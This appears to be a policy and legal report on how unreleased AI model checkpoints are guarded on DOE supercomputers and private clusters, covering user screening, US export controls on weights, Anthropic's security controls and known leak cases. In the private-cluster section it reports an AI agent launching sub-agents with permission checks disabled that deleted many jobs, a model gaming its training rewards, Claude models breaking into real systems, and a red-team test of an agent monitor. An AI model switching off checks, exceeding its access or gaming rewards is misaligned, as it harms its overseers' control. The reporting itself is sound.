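All four can read and download the same weights, though the Chinese student has been through the most scrutiny and the American through none. If the American joins a foreign AI company and takes a copy, the order does not require anyone to know.

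Screening helps against applicants an intelligence agency already suspects, and it probably discourages some people from applying under false pretences. The questionnaire makes it harder to hide a military post or a foreign grant, partly because lying on it is a crime. Repeating the check every two years can find things an earlier check missed.

Screening does not help against an ordinary project member who copies a model out of ambition, carelessness or a wish to keep working on it after leaving. The member may not consider this theft, particularly if their university owns the model. Screening also does not stop a hacker who takes over an approved user's laptop.

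The screening record would be of limited use after a leak. FACTS can show who had approval to use a facility and for how long, but not which files they opened. ALCF has no audit trail for that either, at least for its administrators. FACTS would list the team's foreign members but not its American ones, which could easily lead an investigator to suspect the wrong person.

The principal investigator (PI) has more influence over the risk than DOE's reviewers, because the PI decides how many people join the project and whether they all need the weights. A team of four can give the full checkpoints only to the two members who run the training, whatever their nationality. Once a member copies the weights to a university computer in another country, DOE's approval process no longer controls who reads them, and any remaining legal limits must come from the user agreement or export law.

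## Do export controls cover a checkpoint?

US export controls cover some unreleased checkpoints but rarely require a licence for them. The main rules are the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which apply to goods, software and technical information with civilian uses. Checkpoints from open research normally fall outside the EAR, as long as the team is free to publish its model. A company's secret checkpoints are subject to the EAR, although no entry on the government's list of controlled items has specifically covered model weights since 19 November 2026. Most of the difficult cases arise when a team that meant to publish a model decides to hold it back.

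The regulations are law, but the government's answers to common questions and the advice laboratories give their researchers are only guidance. Neither the law nor the guidance settles how the general rules apply to a half-trained model, so most conclusions about particular checkpoints are inferences.

### What the regulations cover

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the EAR. Under BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* (version of 17 August 2026), the rules apply to everything in the United States, and to everything of US origin anywhere, unless an exclusion applies. A checkpoint on Orion or Flare is in the United States, whoever made it. On a literal reading, a French company that uploads its own secret model to Aurora exports it from the United States when it later downloads it to Paris.

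An item can be subject to the EAR without needing a licence. BIS lists items that need closer control on the Commerce Control List, and anything else subject to the EAR is classified as EAR99. Exporters can send EAR99 items to most countries without a licence, though generally not to embargoed countries, blacklisted organisations or weapons programmes.

Whether the EAR cover model weights is debatable. The regulations cover information only if it counts as "technology", which roughly means information needed to develop, produce or use some item. The weights of a weather model do not obviously help anyone produce anything. But when BIS controlled some weights in 2025, it put them in the technology group of its list, so it evidently thought that weights could qualify. A cautious team will assume that they do.

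Other agencies control some subjects instead. The State Department covers military items and information under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), and DOE covers technology for producing special nuclear materials, such as plutonium. A model trained on missile designs could therefore fall under the State Department's rules, which are much stricter.

### When sharing a checkpoint counts as an export

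Sending a file out of the country is an export, so a controlled checkpoint is exported when a researcher in Paris downloads it from Frontier. Under section 734.13 of the EAR, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States is also an export, known as a deemed export. If a Chinese doctoral student in Chicago opens a controlled file, the file counts as exported to China.

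The EAR define foreign persons more narrowly than DOE does when it screens users. Green card holders are not foreign persons under the EAR, and everyone else is classified by their most recent citizenship or permanent residency. A Canadian citizen born in Shanghai is Canadian for a deemed export, though DOE's access order treats the same person as a national of a country of risk.

The deemed-export rule leaves out object code, the compiled form of a program that a computer runs. If weights were software, a lawyer could argue that they resemble object code and that a foreign student could open them in Chicago without an export taking place, though sending them abroad would still be an export. The argument is weak because BIS has listed weights as technology.

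Whether a job counts as an export depends on whether a foreign person gets to the technology, so sharing a machine with foreign users is not enough by itself. OLCF warns teams with sensitive data that foreign nationals may be on the system while their code runs, and says it configures the machines to keep users to their own parts. Leaving a controlled checkpoint readable by every user is still risky even if nobody opens it, because ALCF, for one, may have no record to prove that nobody did.

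Computing time does not seem to be an export either. BIS long advised that a company providing computing capacity falls outside the EAR because it sends the user no goods, software or technology, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). BIS departed from that advice in November 2026 for foreign data centres that provide large amounts of computing to companies based in China and other countries under US arms embargoes. Frontier and Aurora are in the United States and their operators did not export the chips, so the new rule should not affect them.

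The machines themselves can contain controlled technology. LBNL, the Berkeley laboratory that runs NERSC, tells staff that NERSC's systems include proprietary technology from the manufacturer Cray that foreign nationals cannot access without a licence. Parts of Frontier, which HPE built after buying Cray, are probably restricted in the same way. Ordinary users do not need to see that technology, and their access to a checkpoint is a separate matter.

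### Published work and fundamental research

The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) do not cover technology or software that its makers have released to the public without restricting further sharing, for example by posting it on an open website. A model that users can download only after promising not to share it would probably not qualify for this exclusion.

This publication exclusion also covers some sharing before release. A researcher may send a manuscript, dataset, algorithm or "some other representation of knowledge" to co-authors, including foreign ones, if the researcher intends to make it public once a journal or conference accepts it. A team could argue that this covers a checkpoint sent to a co-author in Paris along with a draft paper. It is unclear whether BIS would accept a file of weights as a representation of knowledge.

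The fundamental-research exclusion is more useful for unreleased checkpoints because it doesn't require prior publication. BIS defines fundamental research as research in science, engineering or mathematics whose results researchers ordinarily publish and share broadly, and for which they have accepted no restrictions "for proprietary or national security reasons". The exclusion covers technology and software that "arises during, or results from" such research, if the researchers intend to publish it. The phrase "arises during" helps bring checkpoints under the exclusion, since a training run produces dozens of them before it has a result.

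The regulations treat researchers as intending to publish their work to the extent that they are free to publish it without restriction. BIS's guidance, *Deemed Exports FAQs*, adds that research meant for publication qualifies for the exclusion even if no journal accepts it. A team that leaves 99 checkpoints on disk because nobody wants them probably keeps the exclusion, since it is free to post them.

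Some kinds of review before publication are compatible with the exclusion:

- a temporary delay to protect patent rights;
- a check by a sponsor to make sure that the paper does not reveal the sponsor's own confidential information;
- a federal laboratory's normal review of what its own scientists publish.

A sponsor's right to veto the results can remove the exclusion, as can a government order that limits which nationalities may see them. A general promise to obey export law does not remove it, because BIS says that a general reference to those laws is not a specific national security control. The export clause that every OLCF user accepts therefore should not affect the exclusion.

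LBNL's guidance to its researchers is a little stricter than the regulations. It requires that the work be fundamental research, that the researchers intend to publish, and that they have accepted no limits on publication or on the citizenship of team members. It also warns that technical information is probably subject to the EAR, at the EAR99 level or higher, if it is confidential or not public. That warning makes sense for a vendor's manual under a non-disclosure agreement, but applying it to every unpublished checkpoint would leave little of the fundamental research exclusion.

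### The control on model weights, from January 2025 to November 2026

The Commerce Control List had an entry for model weights for 22 months. BIS introduced it, as entry 4E091, in the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion (the AI Diffusion Rule), published on 15 January 2025. According to Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI* (2025), the entry covered the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Exporting them to any country required a licence, and for most destinations BIS would start from a presumption of refusal.

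The rule had three exemptions:

- weights that the developer had published;
- closed models made by further training a published model, if the extra training took no more than 10^25 operations or 10 percent of the total, whichever was higher;
- closed models trained with less computing than the most powerful published model.

Under the last of these, the effective threshold would have risen as soon as somebody published a model trained with more than 10^26 operations. A team's closed weights could have needed a licence one month and not the next because a competitor had published a model.

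A grant of time on the leadership machines falls far short of the threshold. Even AuroraGPT's 3 million node-hours would supply only about 10^24 operations at Aurora's measured speed, a hundredth of the threshold, and the faster low-precision arithmetic used in AI training would close only part of the gap. But all earlier training also counted toward the threshold. If a company had already used 10^26 operations to train a model on its own cluster and then fine-tuned it on Aurora for a week, every checkpoint it saved there would have needed a licence before going abroad.

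The rule also eased restrictions on deemed exports to certain permanent employees, a category that would not obviously have included a visiting student. Computing suppliers had some responsibility too. According to the excerpted text in BIS's *AI Diffusion Rule*, they were to treat training a 4E091 model for certain foreign-headquartered organisations as a warning sign that the weights might be sent somewhere the rule did not allow.

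Commerce never enforced any of this. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, it announced that it would not enforce the rule and planned to withdraw it. The rule nevertheless remained in the regulations for another year and a half. In *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision dated 12 May, Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), found that the 2025 rule was still legally in effect. GAO also found that the announcement was itself a rule, which Commerce had to submit to Congress before it could take effect. A company with weights above the threshold was therefore still legally required to get a licence, even though Commerce had publicly said it would not enforce the requirement.

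BIS ended this control in November 2026 with an interim final rule. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the rule removes entry 4E091 and a related provision that had extended the control to weights trained abroad on US chips. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the effective date as 19 November. BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027 and could still change it, but the rule is mainly about chips and data centres, and neither summary mentions a replacement control on weights.

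The government can still restrict a particular model without a general rule. On 12 June 2026, Commerce sent the AI company Anthropic an unpublished letter requiring an export licence before any foreign person anywhere could use its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* reports that a second letter on 26 June exempted some trusted partners, and that Fable returned to general use on 1 July while Mythos remained limited to approved US institutions. Commerce reportedly relied on controls aimed at military intelligence users. The letters did not appear in the Federal Register, where agencies publish their rules.

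Commerce could presumably send a similar letter to a university or a laboratory. Anthropic's models were closed and commercial, so the episode doesn't show what would happen if the recipient claimed the fundamental-research exclusion. A university would have a good argument that its checkpoint was not subject to the EAR, but its foreign students might be locked out while it made that argument.

### Export reviews at Oak Ridge and Argonne

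Under the 2024 PI agreements, OLCF at Oak Ridge reviews the description in every application to identify any export control requirements before the project starts. If the project is controlled, the PI works with the laboratory's export control staff, who set conditions case by case. The PI also certifies that he or she has reviewed the requirements, and the laboratory can reassess the project if its scope changes. The PI accepts these conditions of access by signing, and they apply in addition to the law.

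| | OLCF (Frontier) | ALCF (Aurora) |
|---|---|---|
| Review of each project | From the description, and again if the scope changes | None described in its data policy |
| Export-controlled software | Only with the export control office's approval | Prohibited at present |
| Data under the arms-export rules | Separate storage, with a nationality check | Prohibited unless the PI and ALCF's leadership approve |
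| Who must know whether the work is controlled | PIs, users and anyone overseeing the project | PIs and the ALCF staff who work with the team |

Oak Ridge's review can catch a project whose stated purpose is sensitive, such as modelling a missile's heat shield. It is less suited to AI training, because the reviewers see a plan before the model exists. If a protein model turns out far more capable than expected, the project's scope has not changed, so nothing clearly obliges the PI to go back to the reviewers. The PI still has to know whether the project generates controlled information, but probably has no training in export law and may never have thought of weights as information.

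Argonne's ALCF says "the use of export-controlled codes is prohibited" at present. The ban presumably means software on the Commerce Control List. Under Berkeley's broader definition, which counts EAR99 items as export controlled, it would also exclude much ordinary commercial software. The ban probably does not cover a checkpoint, because weights are not code in the usual sense. ALCF directs PIs with questions to its support address but does not say what happens if a team discovers halfway through training that its model is controlled.

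OLCF has a separate procedure for two kinds of protected data, ITAR data and health records covered by HIPAA, the US medical privacy law. Under version 21.01 of its rules, teams may keep this data only in a directory on the arx file system that only project members can access. Support staff check the nationality of each person the team wants to add, because citizens of some countries may not see the data. Before the project starts, the team must also register the IP addresses of the devices that will connect, and all transfers must go through designated machines over an encrypted connection. The version number suggests that OLCF wrote these rules in 2021, before Frontier opened, so the directory may have changed since.

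The arx rules apply to the data, and OLCF does not say whether a model trained on the data must stay there too. Keeping the checkpoints there would be prudent, since the model may have memorised some of the data. This uncertainty affects Silvia Crivelli's project on veterans' health records, which also has time on Aurora. ALCF prohibits health data unless its leadership approves, so either she has that approval or her team keeps the records off Aurora.

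A nationality check can also affect the fundamental-research exclusion. An ITAR project accepts restrictions for national security reasons, so the exclusion does not cover its checkpoints while those restrictions last. A health project accepts restrictions mainly to protect patients, not for proprietary or national security reasons, so the regulations seem to leave its exclusion intact. Under Berkeley's guidance, however, any citizenship-based restriction removes the exclusion.

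### An open language model

Suppose a university team trains a 70-billion-parameter language model on Aurora and plans to post the final weights on a public website. The team includes a postdoc who works from Paris and a Chinese doctoral student in Illinois. Both read the checkpoints every week.

The EAR don't regulate the postdoc's downloads or the student's access, provided that the checkpoints come from fundamental research and the team is free to publish them. Otherwise, the downloads would count as an export to France and the access as a deemed export to China. The exclusion for fundamental research is law, but applying it to every intermediate checkpoint is an inference, though the text supports it.

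Under the regulations' test, a team that intends to publish only the last of a hundred checkpoints does not thereby bring the others under export controls, because it could publish them too. The case for control is stronger if the team decides at the outset to keep early checkpoints confidential because they lack the final model's refusals. The regulations provide that once researchers, an institution or a company decide to keep technology restricted or proprietary, it "becomes subject to the EAR". The early checkpoints would then be subject to the rules while the final model was not. Posting the final weights would not change this, since the early checkpoints contain different weights that remain unpublished.

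A team that planned to release its model may also decide not to after testing shows that the finished model gives useful help with cyberattacks. From then on the weights are subject to the EAR. The word "once" in the regulations suggests that the change is not retroactive, so the postdoc's earlier downloads should remain lawful. But the copy in Paris is of US origin, so if the postdoc later sends it to a colleague in a third country, that is a re-export under the EAR.

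In practice the change would have little effect on this team. The withheld model would most likely be EAR99, which needs no licence for France and usually none for a Chinese student without ties to a blacklisted organisation or the military. The paper stays outside the rules if the team publishes its findings and withholds only the weights. If the team later lifts its own restriction, the model can qualify as fundamental research again.

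Testing before release is less clear, because the regulations do not list safety checks among the reviews compatible with the exclusion. A team that tests for three months and expects to publish has probably not decided to restrict anything. It would help to record that expectation and the date of any later decision to withhold, because that decision changes the model's legal status.

### A company's closed model

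Suppose a company pays for private use of Frontier, trains a model it will never publish, and has an Indian engineer on the project. Neither exclusion applies. If the engineer opens a checkpoint in Tennessee, that is a deemed export to India, and if she downloads it in Bangalore, it is an ordinary export. Since November 2026 the weights are most likely EAR99 however much compute the training used, so the company probably doesn't need a licence to give her access. It still needs to check that no recipient is on a government blacklist and that nobody will use the model for weapons or military intelligence.

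Using the free route would change little. The EAR would still cover the secret weights, though not any findings the company published. But if the company was otherwise free to publish the weights and delayed releasing them only to file a patent, the checkpoints would stay within the exclusion during the delay. Qubit could be in that position with its drug models if it plans to release the weights.

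Collaborations between universities and companies are easier to get wrong. A company might lend its closed model to a university team, which fine-tunes it on chemistry data and plans to publish all its findings. BIS states that the exclusion does not apply to technology subject to the EAR that researchers receive to do fundamental research. The borrowed model therefore stays under the EAR, and so in effect does the fine-tuned copy, because the university cannot publish the copy without giving away the company's weights.

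A foreign student on that university team is therefore receiving a deemed export, even though the project looks like ordinary open science. A separate adapter file trained by the team could still qualify for the exclusion if the company had agreed to let the team publish it. OLCF's reviewers might not learn the terms of the team's agreement with the company from a project description about chemistry.

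Weights can also come under the EAR as part of a later product. If a French company trains a closed model on Aurora and combines it with its own technology in Paris, the US share can keep the whole mixture under the EAR. Shares of up to 25 percent are exempt for most destinations, and up to 10 percent for the rest. Only US content that is controlled for the destination counts toward the share, which usually excludes EAR99 weights.

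### A protein or materials model

Neither the fundamental-research exclusion nor the publication exclusion has an exception for dangerous biology. The publication exclusion's only exceptions are for certain encryption software and for files that machine tools can use to make firearms. If the University of Chicago team publishes its protein-design model, as it intends to, the weights will no longer be subject to the EAR, even if they could help a weapons maker design a toxin.

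As long as the team is free to publish, a foreign member who reads an unreleased checkpoint is not receiving an export under the EAR. This follows almost directly from the text of the regulations. However, Americans who knowingly support a biological or chemical weapons programme violate the EAR wherever they are and whether or not it covers the files they use. Both facilities also ban work on weapons design.

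Withholding the weights could matter more here than in the language-model case. Once the team restricts the model, someone has to classify it. The Commerce Control List includes technology for producing certain pathogens, toxins and specialised materials, and a model trained specifically to produce one of them might fall under such an entry. A general model of protein structure would be much harder to fit into one. The team can ask BIS for a classification or an advisory opinion. Until BIS answers, it would be safest for the team not to give its Chinese student new access to the weights.

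The exclusion therefore gives a cautious team an incentive to publish a hazardous model. Publishing removes the model from export control, while keeping it private for safety may mean applying for a licence for a colleague who helped to train it. This is partly deliberate, since export control is meant for technology that people keep from general circulation. But the regulations don't distinguish between a company protecting a trade secret and a university holding back something dangerous.

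The team's one way to get outside advice without giving up the exclusion is to voluntarily submit its research to the US government for review before publication. The research still counts as intended for publication if the team then releases it in line with the review. If the government instead imposes the review and keeps the right to refuse permission, the exclusion applies only after the team has satisfied the government's conditions and is free to publish.

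The first step for a materials model is to work out which agency's rules apply. A model that predicts which materials make better battery electrodes raises few problems, but one trained on how to produce plutonium could fall under DOE's own nuclear export rules, and the EAR's exclusions would then not be enough to decide whether it is controlled. OLCF and ALCF also restrict unclassified nuclear information that the government controls, so a PI should discuss such a project with the facility before saving the first checkpoint.

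Some institutions could not easily keep a restricted model. Under University of California policy, Berkeley does not generally accept research that limits publication or excludes people by nationality. If BIS decided that a withheld protein model needed a licence for China, a Berkeley team with a Chinese member would have to obtain the licence, get an exception to the policy, or give up the model.

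## How does custody on a private cluster differ?

Instead of using Frontier or Aurora, a team that wants to keep a model to itself can train on a private cluster owned by its employer or rented from a cloud provider. By its own account, the AI company Anthropic guards its weights much more closely than the two DOE facilities guard their users' files. A second person has to approve requests for the weights, and the network limits how fast data can leave. Outsiders have checked only part of this. The controls also do least to stop staff who already work with the weights, the equivalent of project members on Frontier and Aurora.

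Other leading developers have made broadly similar commitments. According to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, weight security is a common element of the policies of twelve developers, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Amazon. Anthropic has published enough detail to compare with DOE's rules one control at a time.

### Reaching the weights at an AI company

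*Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) accompanied Anthropic's release of Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) is the company's set of protections for models that might significantly help someone with basic scientific training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 could do this but could not rule it out, so it applied the protections as a precaution, with more than 100 new security controls.

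An employee who needs the weights signs in with a physical security key and gives a reason. A second person must approve the request, and the access expires automatically after a limited time. An attacker who steals one employee's login still needs that approval. On Frontier, a project member with read permission can open the file without a second person's approval.

Anthropic described further limits in its February 2026 Risk Report. Only devices that the company manages can sign in to systems holding weights, and people with powerful cloud accounts must sign in again every hour. The systems also reject sensitive operations from unapproved network locations, so a stolen login should be useless on the thief's own computer.

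Some people can still get into a private cluster without asking each time. Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) that it had reduced the number of people and automated accounts with standing access to systems that hold weights or customer data, but it did not say that it had removed them all. In 2025 it was also still working to reduce "exceptions and bypasses" to its controls.

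Anthropic's published controls refer to model weights without separating finished models from intermediate checkpoints, and presumably cover both. The company does keep intermediate checkpoints. In February 2026, it noticed that Claude Mythos Preview, then in training, was learning to game its rewards, so it discarded three days of training and resumed from an earlier checkpoint.

### Slowing a copy down

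Anthropic regards its limits on outbound traffic, which it calls egress bandwidth controls, as its most experimental measure. A large model takes a long time to send over a slow connection, which gives security staff a chance to notice the transfer and block it. The company does not publish the limits. Suppose that one was 10 megabits a second, a hundredth of the speed of the ordinary connection in the earlier download example:

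- Weights of 2 TB would take about 18 days to leave. Anthropic describes its own weights as "multi-terabyte".
- The 140 GB weights of the 70-billion-parameter model would take 31 hours.
- A 25 TB checkpoint from HACC, the galaxy-formation code, would take about 231 days.

The limit protects the largest models best. A thief could also round the 70-billion-parameter model's weights to four bits each, losing some accuracy, and finish sending them in about eight hours. A university-sized model is small enough to steal overnight, so a limit of this kind would need a person or an automatic alarm to watch the traffic.

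DOE's facilities could not impose such a limit on a whole machine, because moving very large files out is part of their job. Under that limit, an astronomer would have to wait 231 days for a checkpoint. A limit on one sensitive project is more plausible, although neither facility's data policy describes one. Anthropic has gone further than a speed limit, and by August 2026 its computing clusters blocked all outbound traffic by default.

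### Encryption, logging and staff

Anthropic mentions encryption only briefly, among its network security measures, and the ten controls in its February 2026 report do not include it. Encryption at rest protects files on disk, while encryption in use protects the weights in memory during training. It is unclear whether Anthropic encrypts weights in use. Its published account of encryption is therefore not much stronger than those of OLCF and ALCF.

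The company says it collects security events in one place, uses automated alerts to flag unusual activity, and sets traps such as decoy systems that no legitimate user would open. ALCF, by contrast, warns that it has no audit trail for access to data, at least by administrators.

But the company's own incidents show gaps. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's post at rud.is about the company's latest risk report, describes one on a cluster with very sensitive resources. An employee whose use of AI was neither logged nor automatically monitored gave an AI agent an open-ended task. The agent started other agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic found out because the jobs were gone. It believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no record that would confirm this. An agent that had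 copied a file instead might have gone unnoticed. Anthropic has since added controls that would very likely have blocked the agents.

According to its safety roadmap as of 19 October 2026, Anthropic also plans to establish "comprehensive, centralized records" of all its critical AI development work by 1 January 2027, so it evidently does not have them yet.

Anthropic says little publicly about how it vets its staff, but its rules for who may use Claude Gov, a version for national security agencies, are clearer. Claude Gov runs on Amazon's classified clouds, where users need at least a Secret clearance and must work from accredited networks. Anthropic did not monitor that use as of February 2026, so it relied heavily on government vetting.

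The only insiders ASL-3 covers are "basic" ones, whom Anthropic defines as people without access to the systems that process weights. It excludes employees who have that access or can request it, along with state-sponsored attackers who specifically target the company. Under this definition, every student who can read a checkpoint on Frontier would count as a sophisticated insider. ASL-3, the most widely published private standard, therefore does not claim to stop the person most likely to copy a university's checkpoint, although approvals and alerts would presumably make copying harder and more likely to be detected.

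### Renting from a cloud provider

Custody on a company's own cluster and on a rented one overlap. Anthropic, for example, uses cloud providers' tools to stop staff from saving weights to storage outside its security perimeter. In October 2026 it also added goals for the physical security of data centres, because it is now building its own. A company that rents its machines leaves physical security mostly to the provider.

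Renting adds people whom the customer did not hire. Anthropic counts an attack on a cloud provider among the ways its weights could be stolen. When it places models on a partner's systems, it requires controls equivalent to its own, including:

- role-based access, which limits each person to what their job requires;
- separation from other customers;
- approval before anyone gets access to a deployed model;
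- protection against insiders;
- logs of who did what;
- penetration tests, in which hired experts try to break in.

These are Anthropic's requirements, and Anthropic has more bargaining power than most customers. A university group renting a few dozen machines will usually get the provider's standard contract. Cloud providers typically secure the buildings, hardware and underlying software, and leave customers to set their own permissions and network rules. If the group's members all share one login and its storage is open to the internet, its checkpoints will be less safe than on Aurora.

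Large providers generally encrypt stored files and can log who opened each one, though customers may have to turn on logging and pay for it. Some newer processors and GPUs can also keep data encrypted in memory, which protects it from the machine's administrators. It is unclear how often large training runs use this feature.

Standard cloud contracts generally leave customers in control of their data and give the provider no right to publish it, although the provider may have to hand it over under a court order. Argonne's non-proprietary agreement allows the government to use and disclose the technical data a project produces. For a company with trade secrets, this legal difference may matter more than any difference in file permissions.

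### What outsiders have checked

Anthropic has several security certifications, including SOC 2 Type 2 and ISO 27001. In a SOC 2 Type 2 audit, an outside auditor tests whether a company's chosen controls worked over a period of months. ISO 27001 covers how a company manages security risks. Both are useful evidence that the company follows its procedures, but neither shows that it could stop a determined thief from taking the weights.

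Outside auditors also reviewed the initial design of the ASL-3 controls and made what Anthropic called important suggestions for improving them, which the company did not describe. In its August 2026 report, Anthropic also blacked out the caveats on six of its ten main weight controls, as rud.is noted, without identifying the six. Anthropic says it makes redactions like these because the details could help attackers. That is sensible, but readers can't tell whether a caveat is trivial or leaves a control almost useless.

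In February and March 2026, an outside researcher from METR spent three weeks attacking the system that monitors Anthropic's internal AI agents. The researcher found several new weaknesses, and Anthropic had fixed only some of them by August. This test is better evidence than a certificate because it found specific faults, though guarding weights is not the system's main purpose.

METR was also due to review some incidents that Anthropic disclosed in July 2026, in which Claude models in a third party's test environment broke into real computer systems. US Rep. Casar's office objected in a letter to Anthropic that the earliest incident had gone undetected for about three months, and that nothing suggested the company's own systems would ever have caught it. Nobody took weights in those incidents, so the objection is more about Anthropic's monitoring than its custody of models.

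California law adds a little outside pressure, though a company can be fined only if someone discovers a violation. SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and Anthropic's framework describes how it protects model weights. Before the bill passed, Anthropic summarised it as requiring companies to report critical safety incidents within 15 days and fining them if they break their published commitments.

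The DOE facilities' accounts are also self-reported, but some are more believable because they are unflattering. ALCF had no obvious reason to invent its lack of an audit trail, and Anthropic had none to invent its description of the deleted jobs. Anthropic's list of controls is harder to assess because a company benefits from a reputation for good security.

### The controls side by side

The table omits the newer machines that DOE shares with companies. For rented clusters, it lists common industry practice and, where noted, Anthropic's requirements for its partners.

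| Control | Anthropic, by its own account | Rented cluster | Frontier and Aurora |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can reach the weights | Approved staff on company devices, with some standing access | People the customer allows, and provider staff as the contract permits | Project members with permission, administrators and, at OLCF, some vendor staff |
| Two-person approval | For requests to reach weights | Up to the customer; Anthropic requires approval controls | None described for opening or copying a file |
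| Limits on outbound traffic | Speed limits; clusters block traffic by default | Up to the customer | None described for members' downloads |
| Encryption at rest | Mentioned without detail | Usual | ALCF has none; OLCF does not list it |
| Encryption in use | Not described | Available on some hardware | Not described |
| Logging | Central logs and alerts, with gaps | Available, sometimes as an option; Anthropic requires it | No audit trail at ALCF, at least for administrators; OLCF may monitor everything but gives no detail |
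| Staff and user vetting | Little published | The provider's own; Anthropic requires insider protections | Published checks for foreign nationals; none for Americans under the DOE order |
| Outside audit | Certifications, design reviews and penetration tests | Usually certifications | None described in the facilities' user policies |

The last entry makes DOE look slightly worse than it is. The department's inspector general evaluates its unclassified cybersecurity every year and publishes the results. The evaluation covers the whole department, so it is a weak check on how either facility handles a particular file.

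### Where the public side is stronger

Anyone can read the rules for Frontier and Aurora. A team can find out that ALCF makes new files readable by everyone by default, or that OLCF's administrators can log in as other users, and plan around both. Because the rules are public, outsiders can also see that some are out of date or contradict each other. Someone whose model is on an AI company's cluster has to rely on a redacted summary.

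DOE's screening of foreign users is also much better documented than anything Anthropic publishes about its staff, although it leaves out American users.

Federal systems have less of a legal advantage over private clusters than their login warnings suggest. The main US hacking statute covers government computers and almost any private computer connected to the internet. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people do not break the statute's ban on exceeding authorised access just by misusing information they are entitled to see. A hacker who broke into Frontier or a private cluster could be prosecuted under the statute, but a project member on either system who copied a checkpoint they were allowed to read probably could not.

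Trade-secret law may even favour private clusters. Prosecutors must show that the owner took reasonable steps to keep the information secret and that its secrecy has economic value. A university that left its checkpoint readable by every user, under an agreement giving the government broad rights to disclose it, would struggle to show either. A company using Oak Ridge's protected proprietary directory would be in a much better position. DOE's one clear extra deterrent is the possible criminal penalties for applicants who lie in their access paperwork.

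### The 2020 attacks on European supercomputers

In May 2020, attackers broke into research computers across Europe. INCIBE's *European supercomputers, victims of cryptojacking* (2020) reports that they hit nearly a dozen supercomputers and data centres in Switzerland, Germany and the United Kingdom. The German count may have been higher than that implies, since Computing's *Supercomputers across Europe compromised by hackers* quotes a *Der Spiegel* journalist who claimed that attackers had hit at least nine supercomputers in Germany, six of which were offline.

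The attackers used stolen credentials for SSH, the standard tool for logging in to a remote computer. Researchers often have accounts at several computing centres, so a login stolen from one can give access to machines at another. SiliconANGLE (2020) reported that in two of the incidents the attackers logged in as an ordinary user and then exploited a flaw in the Linux operating system to gain root access. They installed software that mined the cryptocurrency Monero and ran it only at night to avoid notice.

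The University of Edinburgh took its ARCHER supercomputer offline and replaced every user's password and SSH key, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Other centres in Germany, Spain and Switzerland reported similar incidents.

The attackers seem to have wanted computing time, but with root access they could have read any file on the affected machines. Mining uses a lot of processor time, which administrators can notice. Copying 140 GB of weights once would have left much less evidence, and the centres would have had little reason to look for it.

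The one-time login codes that OLCF and ALCF require would probably have stopped these attackers at the first step. But someone who got in by taking over a researcher's laptop could still have used a similar operating system flaw to gain root access. This could happen even if both facilities were careful, because attackers sometimes find flaws before anyone can fix them.

### The Linwei Ding case

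Google is one of the best-resourced companies in AI, but its engineer Linwei Ding copied confidential files for almost a year. Google had hired him in 2019 to work on the systems that run its AI supercomputers. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* reports that the original indictment alleged he uploaded files to his personal Google Cloud account from May 2022 to May 2023. He was talking to a Chinese start-up about a senior job by about June 2022, and later founded his own company in China. In December 2023, less than two weeks before leaving Google, he downloaded the files to his own computer.

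The files he took described Google's AI chips and the software that joins thousands of them into one machine for training models. They did not include model weights. Prosecutors put the number of files at more than 1,000 in the 2025 indictment. At the trial, they cited more than 500, according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*.

In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions on 20 August, ruling that the evidence did not show Ding knew or intended that his actions would benefit the Chinese government. He called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" in the ruling, according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*.

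On 1 September, Judge Chhabria sentenced Ding to a year minus one day in prison for the trade-secret thefts, followed by two years of supervised release. Chhabria considered the standard range of zero to six months too low. Ding must also pay nearly $190,000 in restitution, according to Miller's *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026). He is appealing, and the State Department has sanctioned his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

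If the judge was right that the theft was clumsy, Google's controls at the time were weak. Ding still worked there seven months after his last upload. He uploaded the files to an account on Google's own cloud service, where traffic from a Google engineer may not have looked unusual, so a limit on data leaving the company might also have missed the transfer.

DOE's screening might well have missed him too. As a Chinese national, he would have needed a background check before getting an account. But his talks with the Chinese start-up began around the time of his first uploads, and a check in 2021 could not have found them. DOE would have checked him again within two years, but perhaps only after he had finished copying.

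### Has anyone stolen a model?

Most known leaks of model weights have come from people who already had them. In March 2023 someone put Meta's LLaMA model online for anyone to download, about a week after Meta began offering it to approved researchers. In January 2024 Mistral, a French AI company, confirmed that an employee of one of its early customers had leaked a version of one of its models. Neither leak required breaking into a computer cluster. A principal investigator who shares an unreleased checkpoint with outside colleagues takes much the same risk.

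Theft of access does less lasting damage than theft of weights. In April 2026, contractors at firms that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw in a data-collection platform to get an access key. They used it to run Mythos Preview for about two weeks. Anthropic contained the breach within 90 minutes of learning about it and said that nobody had reached the weights.

No theft of a checkpoint from Frontier or Aurora, or of research data from any DOE open-science machine, is widely known, but this is weak evidence of safety because a theft could go unnoticed. Nothing in ALCF's published policies suggests that anyone would receive an alert if a project member copied the weights to a laptop, and the model's makers might learn of it only if the model appeared online. Even then, they might not be able to tell whether it had leaked from Aurora, a university server or a collaborator's own drive.

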